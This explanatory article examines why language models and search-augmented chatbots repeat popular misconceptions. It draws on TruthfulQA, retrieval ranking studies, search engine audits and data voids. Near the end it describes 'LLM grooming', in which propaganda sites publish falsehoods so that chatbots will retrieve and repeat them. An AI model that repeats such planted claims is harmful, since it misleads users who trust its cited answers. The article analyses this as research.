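# Retrieval augmentation on questions where web sources share a popular misconception

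## Why do language models repeat popular misconceptions, and how could search help?

Retrieval augmentation means fetching documents for a question and giving them to a language model before it answers. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do the AI summaries that search engines show above their links. Language models produce text by predicting one word after another, and that text can be fluent but wrong. Without documents, a model has only its training to draw on, but given a good encyclopedia article, it can copy the right date or dosage.

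Language models get much of their training text from the web, where people have long repeated myths such as that sugar makes children hyperactive or that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. When a model uses a search tool to check one of these claims, it may be checking the myth against the same source it came from.

### Imitation and invention

An imitative falsehood is a false answer a model gives because that answer is common in the text it learned from. The term comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which defines it as a false answer with high likelihood on the model's training distribution, meaning that someone who had read all the training text would expect that answer to follow the question. Lin, Hilton and Evans contrast this with bad arithmetic. When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643.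 GPT-3 made this error because it had not learned to multiply, not because people on the web believe the answer is 14812.

A fabrication is a false answer that the model makes up rather than learns from human text. The botched multiplication is one, and invented books and people are more familiar examples. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested for fabrication by asking models about businesses, events and products that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The small open model Mistral 7B treated the invented thing as real 78% of the time, and the far larger Llama 3.1 405B did so 2% of the time. The paper's definition of hallucination is stricter than everyday usage and covers only output that conflicts with the training data or with the text in front of the model. By that definition, a model that repeats a myth from its training data is not hallucinating,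 because its output matches the data even though the data are wrong.

More data and larger models may not help, because training rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever people actually wrote. Suppose that 60% of the training passages that answer some question give the myth and 40% give the truth. The best possible predictor then puts 60% on the myth, and if it always outputs its most probable answer, it gives the myth every time. More text from the same web leaves the split at 60 to 40, and a larger model only estimates that split more precisely. This example is simplified, since models also use context, and a prompt that reads like a medical journal can draw out a different answer from one that reads like a forum post. Lin and colleagues expected that as models grew, errors from poor learning, such as mistakes in multiplication, would shrink, while imitative falsehoods, such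 as popular myths, would increase, a pattern they called inverse scaling.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests the prediction with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Even "No comment" counted as truthful, so they scored informativeness separately.

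The best model of 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for one human participant. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% compared with 87%. The participant answered a random sample of 250 questions and had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question.

Larger models were indeed less truthful. The biggest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open relative of GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you get seven years of bad luck.

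Odd phrasing, rather than imitation, may have caused the failures, since Lin and colleagues had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models were more truthful on these controls, which suggests that phrasing was not the main problem. The GPT-Neo/J result also counts against the phrasing explanation, because nobody had filtered the questions against those models. Lin and colleagues conceded that a subtler weakness, related to meaning rather than form, was harder to rule out, but imitation looks like the better explanation for most of the failures.

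Inverse scaling on TruthfulQA has not lasted. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025, the benchmark's creators reported that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored close to the human level on a new version that offers one true and one false answer. Even base models, which are trained only on raw text, seem to improve with size. Chat models still do much better than base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model's behaviour, contributes a good deal to the higher scores. Small models continue to struggle. In *TriEval* (2026), Mistral 7B got 19 of 30 TruthfulQA questions right, and the questions that most often misled all the models were about widely repeated myths. This is the expected pattern, but 30 questions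 is weak evidence for it.

A high score on TruthfulQA also means less than it used to. Bang and colleagues found that the questions had got into models' training data and that some of the official answers were wrong. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed on Turner's website, TurnTrout, that simple test-taking tricks could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. One such trick is to rule out options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. Their working implementation got about two thirds.

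The two-answer version fixed that problem, but the true answer can still often be identified without reading the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite a small language model that another team trained on the answer options alone, which reached 83%. Most of the signal comes from negation. The team reports on the paper's project page that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is hard to avoid in a test about myths, because true answers often begin by denying the myth.

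TruthfulQA is limited as a test of retrieval because its standard form collects closed-book answers, meaning answers a model gives without retrieved documents. A model can do well on it and still answer incorrectly when given a page that repeats the misconception.

### Do people lose most of their body heat through the head?

This question is a good test case because the myth about heat loss through the head is widespread, the correction is easy to find, and the truth is slightly complicated. Vreeman and Carroll (2008), in *Festive medical myths*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, list it among beliefs that the evidence does not support, although a US Army survival manual repeated it. They think it probably began with an old military experiment in which scientists put people in arctic survival suits, left their heads bare, and measured their heat loss in extreme cold. Most of the heat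 left through the head because only the head was exposed. Had the subjects worn swimsuits, Vreeman and Carroll write, the head would have accounted for no more than 10% of the heat loss. They cite a 2004 *New York Times* column for that figure.

A laboratory study they also cite provides firmer evidence. In *Thermal effects of whole head submersion in cold water on nonshivering humans*, Pretorius, Bristow and colleagues (2006) gave eight men drugs to stop them shivering and lowered them into water at 17°C, with the head either above or below the surface. When the men wore only swimsuits, submerging the head added 10% to their total heat loss, roughly in line with the head's share of the body's surface, which is about 7%. But across the swimsuit trials and the trials in insulated suits, submerging the head made the core cool 42% faster on average. The researchers suggest that cold on the face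 and scalp changes blood flow, so that the lost heat comes out of a smaller mass of warm tissue. On this evidence, Vreeman and Carroll's claim that any uncovered part of the body lowers core temperature "proportionally" is too simple.

People generally don't lose most of their body heat through the head, which loses heat roughly in line with its share of exposed skin. A careful answer also mentions clothing, because George Havenith, a thermal physiologist at Loughborough University, points out in Saga's *Do you really lose 80% of body heat through your head?* that a fully dressed person with a bare head does lose most of their heat from the head.

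A search might return two pages that disagree about heat loss, both from publishers that look respectable. In *Protect Yourself in Cold Weather*, the Texas city of Lake Jackson tells residents that "Most of your body heat is lost through your head". In the Cleveland Clinic's *Do You Really Lose Most of Your Body’s Heat Through Your Head?* (2021), the emergency physician Thomas Waters puts the figure at around 10% for adults, and somewhat higher for children, whose heads are larger relative to their bodies. Waters credits the 10% to "a 2008 study", apparently the *BMJ* article, which took the number from a newspaper. The correction is sound, but like the myth, it spread by repetition.

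### From question to answer

A system with retrieval takes four steps to answer the question, and the myth can get in at any of them.

Search begins with a query, which the language model often writes itself from the user's words. The model's prior, meaning the probability it gives each possible answer based on its training, affects the search terms it chooses. A model with a strong prior for the myth might search for "why is most body heat lost through the head". That query assumes the myth is true, so it is a good match for pages that repeat it.

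Next, a search engine ranks pages by how closely they match the query and by signs that they are popular or useful. Lake Jackson's sentence matches the question almost word for word. A close match shows that a page is on topic, but the page can still be false.

Because pages are long, the system usually extracts passages and keeps those that seem closest to the question. This can misrepresent a debunking page, which states a myth in order to correct it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Myths and Tips About Dressing for Winter* has the heading "Myth: You lose body heat through your head", with the correction in the paragraph below. If the system keeps the heading's claim but drops the word "Myth" and the paragraph, the model receives the misconception as a claim from a famous hospital. The Cleveland Clinic page carries a similar risk because it opens with a reader's question about losing half of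 the body's heat through the head.

Finally, the model writes an answer based on the passages, the question and its own prior. A knowledge conflict occurs when a retrieved document contradicts the prior or another document. A model may repeat the claim on Lake Jackson's page if it retrieves only that page, but it may still answer from its prior if it retrieves only the Cleveland Clinic's. Given both, it could compromise and report that people lose "between 10% and 50%" of their heat through the head, a range that no measurement supports.

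### Missing facts and shared myths

Retrieval corrects fabrications more easily than misconceptions because a system can look up a missing fact. Before using invented names like Storyhouse, Bang and colleagues ran them through a search engine to confirm that nothing came up. A chatbot could run the same search, and the empty result would be good reason to doubt that the shop exists. When the fact does exist, such as the date of an obscure treaty, one decent page is usually enough to answer the question, because the model has no strong prior that conflicts with it and there is no popular wrong date for the page to repeat.

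Search is much better at exposing a model's errors when the model and the retrieved page fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 30% of such questions wrong from memory, and the page it retrieves is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, and even then they will rarely give the same wrong answer. In nearly every other case where one is wrong, they disagree, which signals a possible error.

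When a question involves a myth, the model's errors and the errors in the retrieved pages are related. The model learned from the same sort of pages that are wrong about body heat, so a question that fools the model is more likely than average to bring back pages with the same mistake. The retrieved text then agrees with the model's answer. The system treats this agreement as confirmation, and it looks like confirmation to the user too, because the answer comes with a citation.

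In 2021, Lin and colleagues thought retrieval could be combined with better training, "provided that models can avoid retrieving from unreliable sources", and OpenAI was soon testing WebGPT, a web-searching model, on their TruthfulQA questions. Every question came with a source that supports the true answer, often a Wikipedia page, and the participant who scored 94% could consult the web. Corrections to most of these myths are therefore available online, but a system has to find them among the pages that repeat the mistake, and the model has to rely on them over what it learned in training.

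## Why do search engines return pages that repeat a myth?

Search engines rank pages mainly by relevance to the query and by popularity, which they infer from signals such as links and clicks. Neither measures whether a page is accurate. A University of Waterloo researcher, explaining the risks of health searches, described the results as "relevant to your query, not necessarily results that have correct information". Popular pages are often good, because people link to good encyclopedias, but they also link to pages that confirm what they already believe.

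A chatbot may use a commercial search engine or run its own search over a stored collection of documents. In both cases, the first pass covers a huge number of pages, so it has to use little computation per page. Methods that do this compare either the words or the overall subject of the query and the page.

### Matching words

The best-known word-matching formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. For a query Q, it gives a page D this score, added up over every query word t:

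score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k + 1) / [f(t, D) + k × (1 − b + b × length(D) / average length)]

Here f(t, D) is the number of times word t appears on page D, and IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constant k, often set to 1.2, controls how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and b, often set to 0.75, controls how much a page's length lowers its score.

Suppose someone searches for "is most of your body heat lost through your head". One passage contains Lake Jackson's claim that most body heat "is lost through your head" and is 100 words long, the average for its collection. Another passage is identical except that it has "is not lost". Because "not" isn't in the query, it affects the score only by making the passage one word longer, which lowers the score by less than half a percent.

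A correction can rank much lower if it doesn't use the query's words. "The head accounts for about 10% of heat loss" shares little with the query beyond "head" and "heat", so it ranks well below both passages. A debunking page that quotes the myth in both its heading and its text ranks higher, because repeated words add to the score. With the usual constants, a second appearance raises a word's contribution by 37.5% on a page of average length. The formula gives higher scores to pages that repeat the searcher's words, whether they endorse or reject the myth.

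Correct and incorrect numbers are also hard for a search engine to tell apart. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the records that AI agents keep for themselves, compared true records with copies that had one wrong digit. BM25 gave both versions the same score. It would likewise give the same score to two otherwise identical pages, one putting heat loss through the head at 10% and the other at 50%, unless the query included one of those figures.

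### Matching meanings

Many newer systems use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system computes the embedding of every page in advance, then scores each page by taking the dot product of its embedding with the query's:

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

In a simplified example, each embedding has only three numbers, which stand for body heat, heads and denial. The query and the passage with the myth might both be (0.8, 0.6, 0), which gives the passage a score of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The correction has the same subject plus a little denial, so it might be (0.784, 0.588, 0.196) and score 0.98. A page about head lice, at (0, 1, 0), scores 0.6. The ranking correctly puts the lice page last but barely separates the myth from its correction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands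 of numbers without clear labels, but the problem is similar because a denial barely changes a passage's subject.

Developers train embedding models to place a query near passages that match it and far from those that don't. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested how this affects a model's ability to tell true sentences from false ones by comparing 12 embedding and reranking models with the language models they were built on. Each question had one true sentence and three slightly altered false ones. The original language models gave the true sentence the highest probability 60–70% of the time, while the embedding models typically gave it the highest score only 25–35% of the time. Guessing would get 25%.

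The researchers then gave the best embedding model 1,000 candidate sentences per question instead of four. It ranked the true sentence first 26.6% of the time, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. This is about the rate one would expect if the model found the four sentences that belonged to the question and then chose among them almost at random. When the researchers reworded the true sentences to look less like the question, accuracy fell to around 30% on questions the model had previously got right. The model was scoring sentences by their similarity to the question, so it ranked the true sentence first only when that sentence was the most similar.

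### Can a ranker notice the word "not"?

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests rankers on 2,556 pairs of passages that differ by a negation. In one passage, cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada"; in its counterpart, steel replaced nickel there too. For each passage, crowd workers wrote a question that only that passage could answer. A ranker gets credit for a pair only if it puts the right passage first for both questions, so random ranking scores 25%, and a ranker that always puts the same passage first for both questions scores zero.

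No embedding model scored above 12%. Most of their errors came from ranking the same passage first for both questions, not from reversing the negations. The best result, 50.6%, came from a large cross-encoder, which reads the query and the page together instead of comparing separately computed lists of numbers. Three people who each tried ten pairs got them all right.

Rankers have since improved. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues found one embedding model that scored 39%, though the other new ones they tried scored below chance. A newer cross-encoder scored 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that the team asked to rank the passages, scored 77%. Such models are too slow and expensive to read a whole collection, so systems use them to reorder a short list that a cheaper method has already chosen. Even a better reranker can't add a correction that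 is missing from that list.

A ranker with a perfect score on NevIR could still return pages that repeat a myth. Weller and colleagues excluded yes/no questions because both passages would be relevant to them. For example, pages that answer "yes" and pages that answer "no" are both relevant to "Do people lose most of their body heat through the head?" Even a ranker that understands negation perfectly has no basis for ranking the true answer higher unless it also judges truth.

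*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test. A language model rewrote the relevant part of a document to support the opposite claim, producing about 63,000 pairs of originals and edits. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3 and Jina, scored the original higher in 56% and 52% of the pairs they retrieved, close to chance. BM25 did so in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those where the edit changed less than 2% of the text.

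BM25 may have preferred the true originals because of how its formula scores edited text, rather than because word matching can detect falsehood. Rewriting can remove words that match the query, and adding a "not" makes a document slightly longer, which slightly lowers its score. BM25 would then consistently score the original a little higher, whichever version was true. If the researchers had started with myths and edited in the corrections, BM25 would probably have favoured the myths.

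False pages can be as relevant as true ones, so a system that finds more good pages tends to find more bad ones too. In the TREC Health Misinformation track, a yearly competition, teams tried to rank helpful pages high and harmful ones low. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) reports that the entry most similar to an ideal list of helpful pages, with a score of 0.203, also scored 0.168 for similarity to a list of harmful ones. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes a similar problem a year earlier, when the team's methods for combining relevance with estimates of credibility tended to improve helpfulness "at the expense of harmfulness".

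### Short claims and long corrections

Myths also tend to be written in a form that embedding models score highly. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of passages built from Wikipedia articles that differed in one feature, using 250 queries for each test. The models gave higher scores to passages that were short, put the answer at the start, used exactly the same name as the query, or repeated that name.

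The team then tested whether these preferences outweigh the presence of an answer. One passage named the subject several times but did not answer the question, while the other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated text. Across eight models, the passage with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs. The test was deliberately harsh. In one case, the answer to a question about a video game was inside a description of a Nigerian town, and no debunking page is that muddled.

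Still, these preferences put corrections at a disadvantage. Lake Jackson's claim is one short sentence in the searcher's own words, while the Cleveland Clinic needs several paragraphs to correct it. The title of the clinic's page partly makes up for this by repeating the question almost word for word. Splitting the page into passages would make each piece of the explanation shorter, but could also separate it from the title that helped the page match.

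### What search engines return

Commercial search engines use many signals besides text matching, so their results can be better or worse than these experiments suggest. The best evidence about those results comes from audits, in which researchers submit queries and check the pages returned.

An early study by Ryen White of Microsoft found that more than half of Bing's answers to yes/no medical questions were wrong, and that the engine tended to rank "yes" answers higher. *Content Bias in Online Health Search* later looked for sources of this bias in the indexed pages, the ranking features, and the wording of the query. Changing the ranking formula can't remove all of the bias if the index contains more "yes" pages than "no" pages.

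In *Misbeliefs and Biases in Health-Related Searches*, Bondarenko, Shirshakova and colleagues (2021) took 30 frequent questions about folk remedies from the logs of the Russian search engine Yandex, such as whether milk thistle can cure hepatitis, and checked the medical literature for the answers. They then read the snippets, the short previews under each link, for the top ten results. Where the right answer was "no", 44% of Yandex's snippets endorsed the remedy, 6% rejected it, and the rest gave no clear answer. When they translated the questions into English and searched Google, 32% of the snippets were wrong and 47% were right.

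Those percentages for Yandex come from only 16 questions and 160 snippets, and some of the official answers are debatable. The researchers marked "no" as the right answer to whether pregnant women can drink coffee, though health agencies generally allow small amounts. Without the coffee questions, Yandex's results are slightly worse, with 46% of snippets endorsing a false belief and under 4% rejecting one.

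Half of the questions asked whether a remedy works, and the other half asked how to use it. For the remedies that don't work, the two forms returned nearly equal numbers of endorsements, at 34 of 80 and 36 of 80 snippets, even though the second form assumes that the remedy works. Individual remedies differed more. For milk thistle, asking how to use it returned eight endorsements in ten snippets, compared with two when the question was whether it works. For garlic as a treatment for thrush, the pattern reversed.

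Errors are less common on a broader set of questions. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo on 150 health questions, using software to read the answers from the pages. About 10–15% of the results gave a wrong answer. More often, pages gave no clear answer. This happened for 15 to 20 questions in each set of 50 at any given rank, which leaves fewer chances for a correct page to outweigh a wrong one.

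### Conspiracy theories

Results on conspiracy theories depend heavily on the search engine. In *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021) used automated browsers in Ohio, California and London to submit six queries to five engines in March and May 2021. They classified each first-page result by whether it promoted, debunked, merely mentioned or did not mention a conspiracy theory.

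Google returned almost no pages that promoted a conspiracy theory, apart from a few for "new world order". Yandex returned the most. For "flat earth" and "illuminati", between a quarter and a half of the results on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo promoted the theory. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo partly rely on Bing, so these three engines are not independent evidence. Stanford FSI's *Bing’s Top Search Results Contain an Alarming Amount of Disinformation* also found a gap between Bing and Google. A Bing search for "fluoride" returned pages accusing the US government of poisoning its people, while Google's top 50 results contained no conspiracy pages.

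Urman and colleagues attribute Google's results to the company's efforts to reduce misinformation. If they are right, the difference comes from work an engine does beyond ranking pages by relevance, so a chatbot that searches its own collection with embeddings won't get that benefit automatically.

More recent audits show that query wording still matters. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) examined searches on LGBTIQ+ topics and measured the share of results from sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates websites, had linked to disinformation. Negatively worded queries raised that share from 2% to 14% on Yandex and from 3% to 9% on Mojeek, a smaller engine. On Bing, it stayed below 0.5% regardless of wording. Bing's result is encouraging, but counting flagged sites misses myths on respectable ones, such as a city government's website.

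*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) found a larger effect in TikTok's search for videos about breast cancer. When queries about noticing symptoms used the vocabulary of alternative medicine, 68 of 76 result lists had possible misinformation in the top ten. With medical vocabulary, about 6–7% of relevant results contained possible misinformation. Some of this gap is expected, because searches for alternative medicine return videos about alternative medicine. But even the carefully worded query "evidence-based breast cancer recovery" returned possible misinformation in 15 of 55 relevant results.

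### Answer boxes

Search engines show AI summaries, which combine several pages, and featured snippets, which are passages copied from one page. Either can leave out the part of a page that made it accurate. Weller and colleagues reproduce a Google answer box that listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth as things to do after a seizure. The University of Utah page it came from had listed these as things not to do.

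Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, collected Google's AI summaries and featured snippets for 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. AI summaries appeared for 84% of the queries and featured snippets for 33%. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent a third of the time, so a user who reads only one may get an answer that the other contradicts. The researchers measured consistency rather than accuracy, so this doesn't show how often either was wrong. They found no evidence that the AI summaries echoed the positive or negative slant of a query.

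AI summaries usually reflect the pages they cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims from Google's summaries and found 89% consistent with the cited pages. But when a cited page repeats a myth, a faithful summary repeats it too, and checking the summary against that page won't reveal the error.

### Famous myths and uncorrected myths

How much this matters for a particular myth depends on whether anyone has corrected it. If a myth is famous, newspapers, hospitals and fact-checkers write pages about it, often using the myth's own wording in their titles, which helps those pages rank well. A search for the body heat myth can find the Cleveland Clinic's article for the same reason it finds Lake Jackson's advice. Urman and colleagues found that all the engines commonly returned debunking pages for "flat earth", and that most results for "qanon" debunked the theory on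 every engine except Yandex.

Other false beliefs are too minor for anyone to write a page debunking them. The truth may appear only in a medical journal, in words that no searcher would use, or there may just be no evidence for the belief. Bondarenko's team found no research on whether garlic helps with toothache, and few people publish a page to say that research is missing. On Yandex, 12 of the 20 snippets about garlic and toothache endorsed the remedy and one rejected it. For four of the eight remedies that don't work, none of the 20 snippets gave the correct answer, "no", and 17 snippets endorsed leeches for haemorrhoids.

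These were frequent questions, so a belief can be common among searchers and still go uncorrected. Even for a topic as well known as "9/11", none of the five engines returned a page debunking conspiracy theories. Urman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a data void, a query for which little or no good material exists, because accurate pages describe the attacks without arguing against the theories. A more specific query might find the rebuttals, since wording affects which pages an engine returns. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* describes how searches that contain an unusual phrase from a misleading article, such as "engineered famine", often bring up unreliable pages.

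None of these audits drew its myths at random, so they can't show what share of misconceptions have a correction on the first page of results. The remedy study suggests that uncorrected beliefs are not rare, but it covers eight pairs of ailments and remedies on one engine, and Google did much better overall on the same questions. TruthfulQA is little help because all its questions come with a source for the true answer. Researchers usually test myths they have heard of, which are the most likely to have been corrected, so their tests probably make corrections look easier to find than they are for misconceptions in general.

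## What happens when almost no accurate page exists?

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term "data void" for searches where the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. In early 2018, a search for it returned mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the town, so the void did little harm, but a false page about it would have had almost no competition for the top results.

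Accurate pages about a popular misconception usually exist, but the pages that repeat it outnumber or outrank them. In a data void, the accurate pages are missing. If a search finds 100 pages about a myth about body heat, and 60 repeat it while 40 correct it, a better ranking could put the corrections first. If a search finds only three pages about an obscure rumour and all three repeat it, no ranking can help.

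The model's prior is probably also weaker when almost no accurate page exists. Training data usually includes many copies of both a famous myth and its correction, so the model can compare a retrieved page with what it learned. A rumour that began this morning isn't in the training data, so the model can judge it only by how plausible it sounds.

### Types of data void

The 2019 edition of the report lists five types. The first is breaking news, which leads many people to search for a name that few pages mention. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017.

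Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators invent and surround with their own material before the public hears them. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) gives the example of "crisis actors", a phrase that members of conspiracy forums coined for survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. It reached national news six years later, after another shooting. The news anchor Anderson Cooper said it on air, boyd told PBS, and "millions of people poured into Google", where they found conspiracy theories.

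Outdated terms are words that people still search for after most writers have stopped using them, as might happen with an old name for a disease. Fragmented concepts are related ideas that manipulators separate so that people who use different words see different information. For example, searches for "estate tax" and "death tax" could return pages with opposite politics, although both are the same tax.

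Golebiewski and boyd write that the last type, problematic queries, keeps returning bad results until someone publishes something better. One example was "black on white crime", a phrase that few websites outside white supremacist circles used. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed it into Google and that the first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. News coverage after the murders gave search engines other pages to return.

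Some voids arise without deliberate manipulation. The 2018 edition describes image searches for "CEO" that returned dozens of pictures of white men, partly because stock photo companies rarely labeled pictures of anyone else that way.

### How a void becomes a misconception

A false claim can become a popular misconception if it spreads before anyone publishes an accurate page. Within hours of the Sutherland Springs shooting, the false claim that the gunman belonged to antifa, a loose movement of left-wing anti-fascists, reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search engines cut the headline off after "Murders", so it appeared to state the rumour as fact.

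After VICE and the fact-checking site Snopes eventually published corrections, accurate pages existed but had to compete with the false ones, as they do for body heat. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls worrying about how quickly people could build a conspiracy theory around breaking news, before anyone knew enough to report it properly.

Fact-checkers never examine most false narratives, and they often take days or weeks to examine the rest, according to *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Unreliable sites also reuse each other's stories, so a search can turn up several pages that seem to confirm one another but share a single source.

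### When searching makes people believe false news

Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021 to test how searching online to check a news story affects whether people believe it. They picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and asked professional fact-checkers to rate them. In the first experiment, about 3,000 Americans judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online first. The encouragement made people 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a rise of 5.7 percentage points, which implies an increase from about 30% to 36%.

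In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

The third experiment used the same articles several months later, after fact-checkers had time to respond, but searching still made people 18% more likely to believe the articles. A fourth, on articles about COVID-19, found a 20% increase. In the fifth, which required people to use Google, belief rose by 10.7 percentage points.

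The team also recorded the Google results in the fifth experiment. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, by NewsGuard's ratings. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the articles than those who hadn't searched. This doesn't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, because results depend partly on search terms, and people who choose different terms may differ in other ways.

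The wording of a query greatly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The original article explains only part of this gap, since the figures were still 57% and 18% when the researchers excluded it. The phrase "engineered famine" came from one of these articles, and 63% of searches that included it returned an unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. A chatbot that copies a user's phrase into its query could also retrieve unreliable sites.

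Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth. Finding other coverage may make any story seem more credible, whether or not that coverage is accurate. The fact-checkers often disagreed, so the classification of the articles was somewhat uncertain. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose rating didn't depend on a single fact-checker, the effects were in the same direction, but some were no longer statistically significant.

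### When searching corrects a false belief

Other researchers have found that searching reduces false beliefs. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) asked people in Japan about the claim that Zainichi Koreans, who are long-term Korean residents, make up more than 20% of welfare recipients. The official figure is about 1.7%. One group searched for information on this claim for five to ten minutes, while a control group searched for information on an unrelated claim. Afterwards, 25.6% of the first group believed the welfare claim, compared with 37.9% of the control group.

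About half of the people assigned to each group didn't finish, but a second experiment with 2,189 people also found a reduction in belief. Belief fell even among people the researchers had told to look for information they agreed with. However, searching also left people feeling slightly colder towards Koreans, perhaps because they had read hostile pages.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, Kessler and Humprecht (2023) showed 105 people in Switzerland misleading videos about COVID-19 vaccines and then let them search for as long as they liked. Participants' attitudes to vaccination improved after the search. Only about 8% of the web pages they read contained completely false claims, and about 9% contained half-truths. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because every participant searched and most were already vaccinated.

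The results most likely differ because some topics had more accurate pages than others. The Japanese claim was about a number the government publishes, and most people said the site that helped them most was neutral and factual. Health agencies, newspapers and fact-checkers had written a great deal about COVID-19 vaccines by the time of the Swiss study. Aslett and colleagues mostly tested new stories, whose details few reliable sites had covered.

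A well-covered subject can still contain voids, since thousands of good pages about a virus may not cover the claim in yesterday's article. Their COVID-19 experiment therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, even though reliable pages about the pandemic were plentiful. The experiments also differed in country, instructions and what they measured, and none of them varied only the supply of accurate pages.

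### Did propagandists fill the void on purpose?

Chatbots that search the web also run into data voids, and researchers disagree about how much of the result is deliberate in the case of the Pravda network, roughly 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) recounts an earlier warning from the American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. NewsGuard then reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Both organisations called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing falsehoods so that language models will repeat them.

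Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that false claims are deliberately planted on topics with few accurate pages. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells a product meant to protect chatbots from false claims. In one example, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 pilot, Jepp Hansen, and reported him killed in Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military denied having an F-16 instructor by that name, but chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story as fact. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek's correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

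Accurate pages on a topic can be scarce in one language but not in another. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda sites in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where fewer reliable pages exist.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that data voids explain the problem better than manipulation does. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and just four of those answers used them to support the claim.

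All 34 of these citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream news had hardly covered, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. No chatbot cited a Pravda site when asked the broad question of whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have led to citations on broad questions too.

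That argument is weaker than it looks, because propaganda should have the most influence where it has the least competition, so both explanations predict more citations on narrow questions. The researchers reply that Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk instead of concentrating on neglected topics. This is evidence about the network's aims, but sites that republish in bulk will fill some voids even if nobody planned it.

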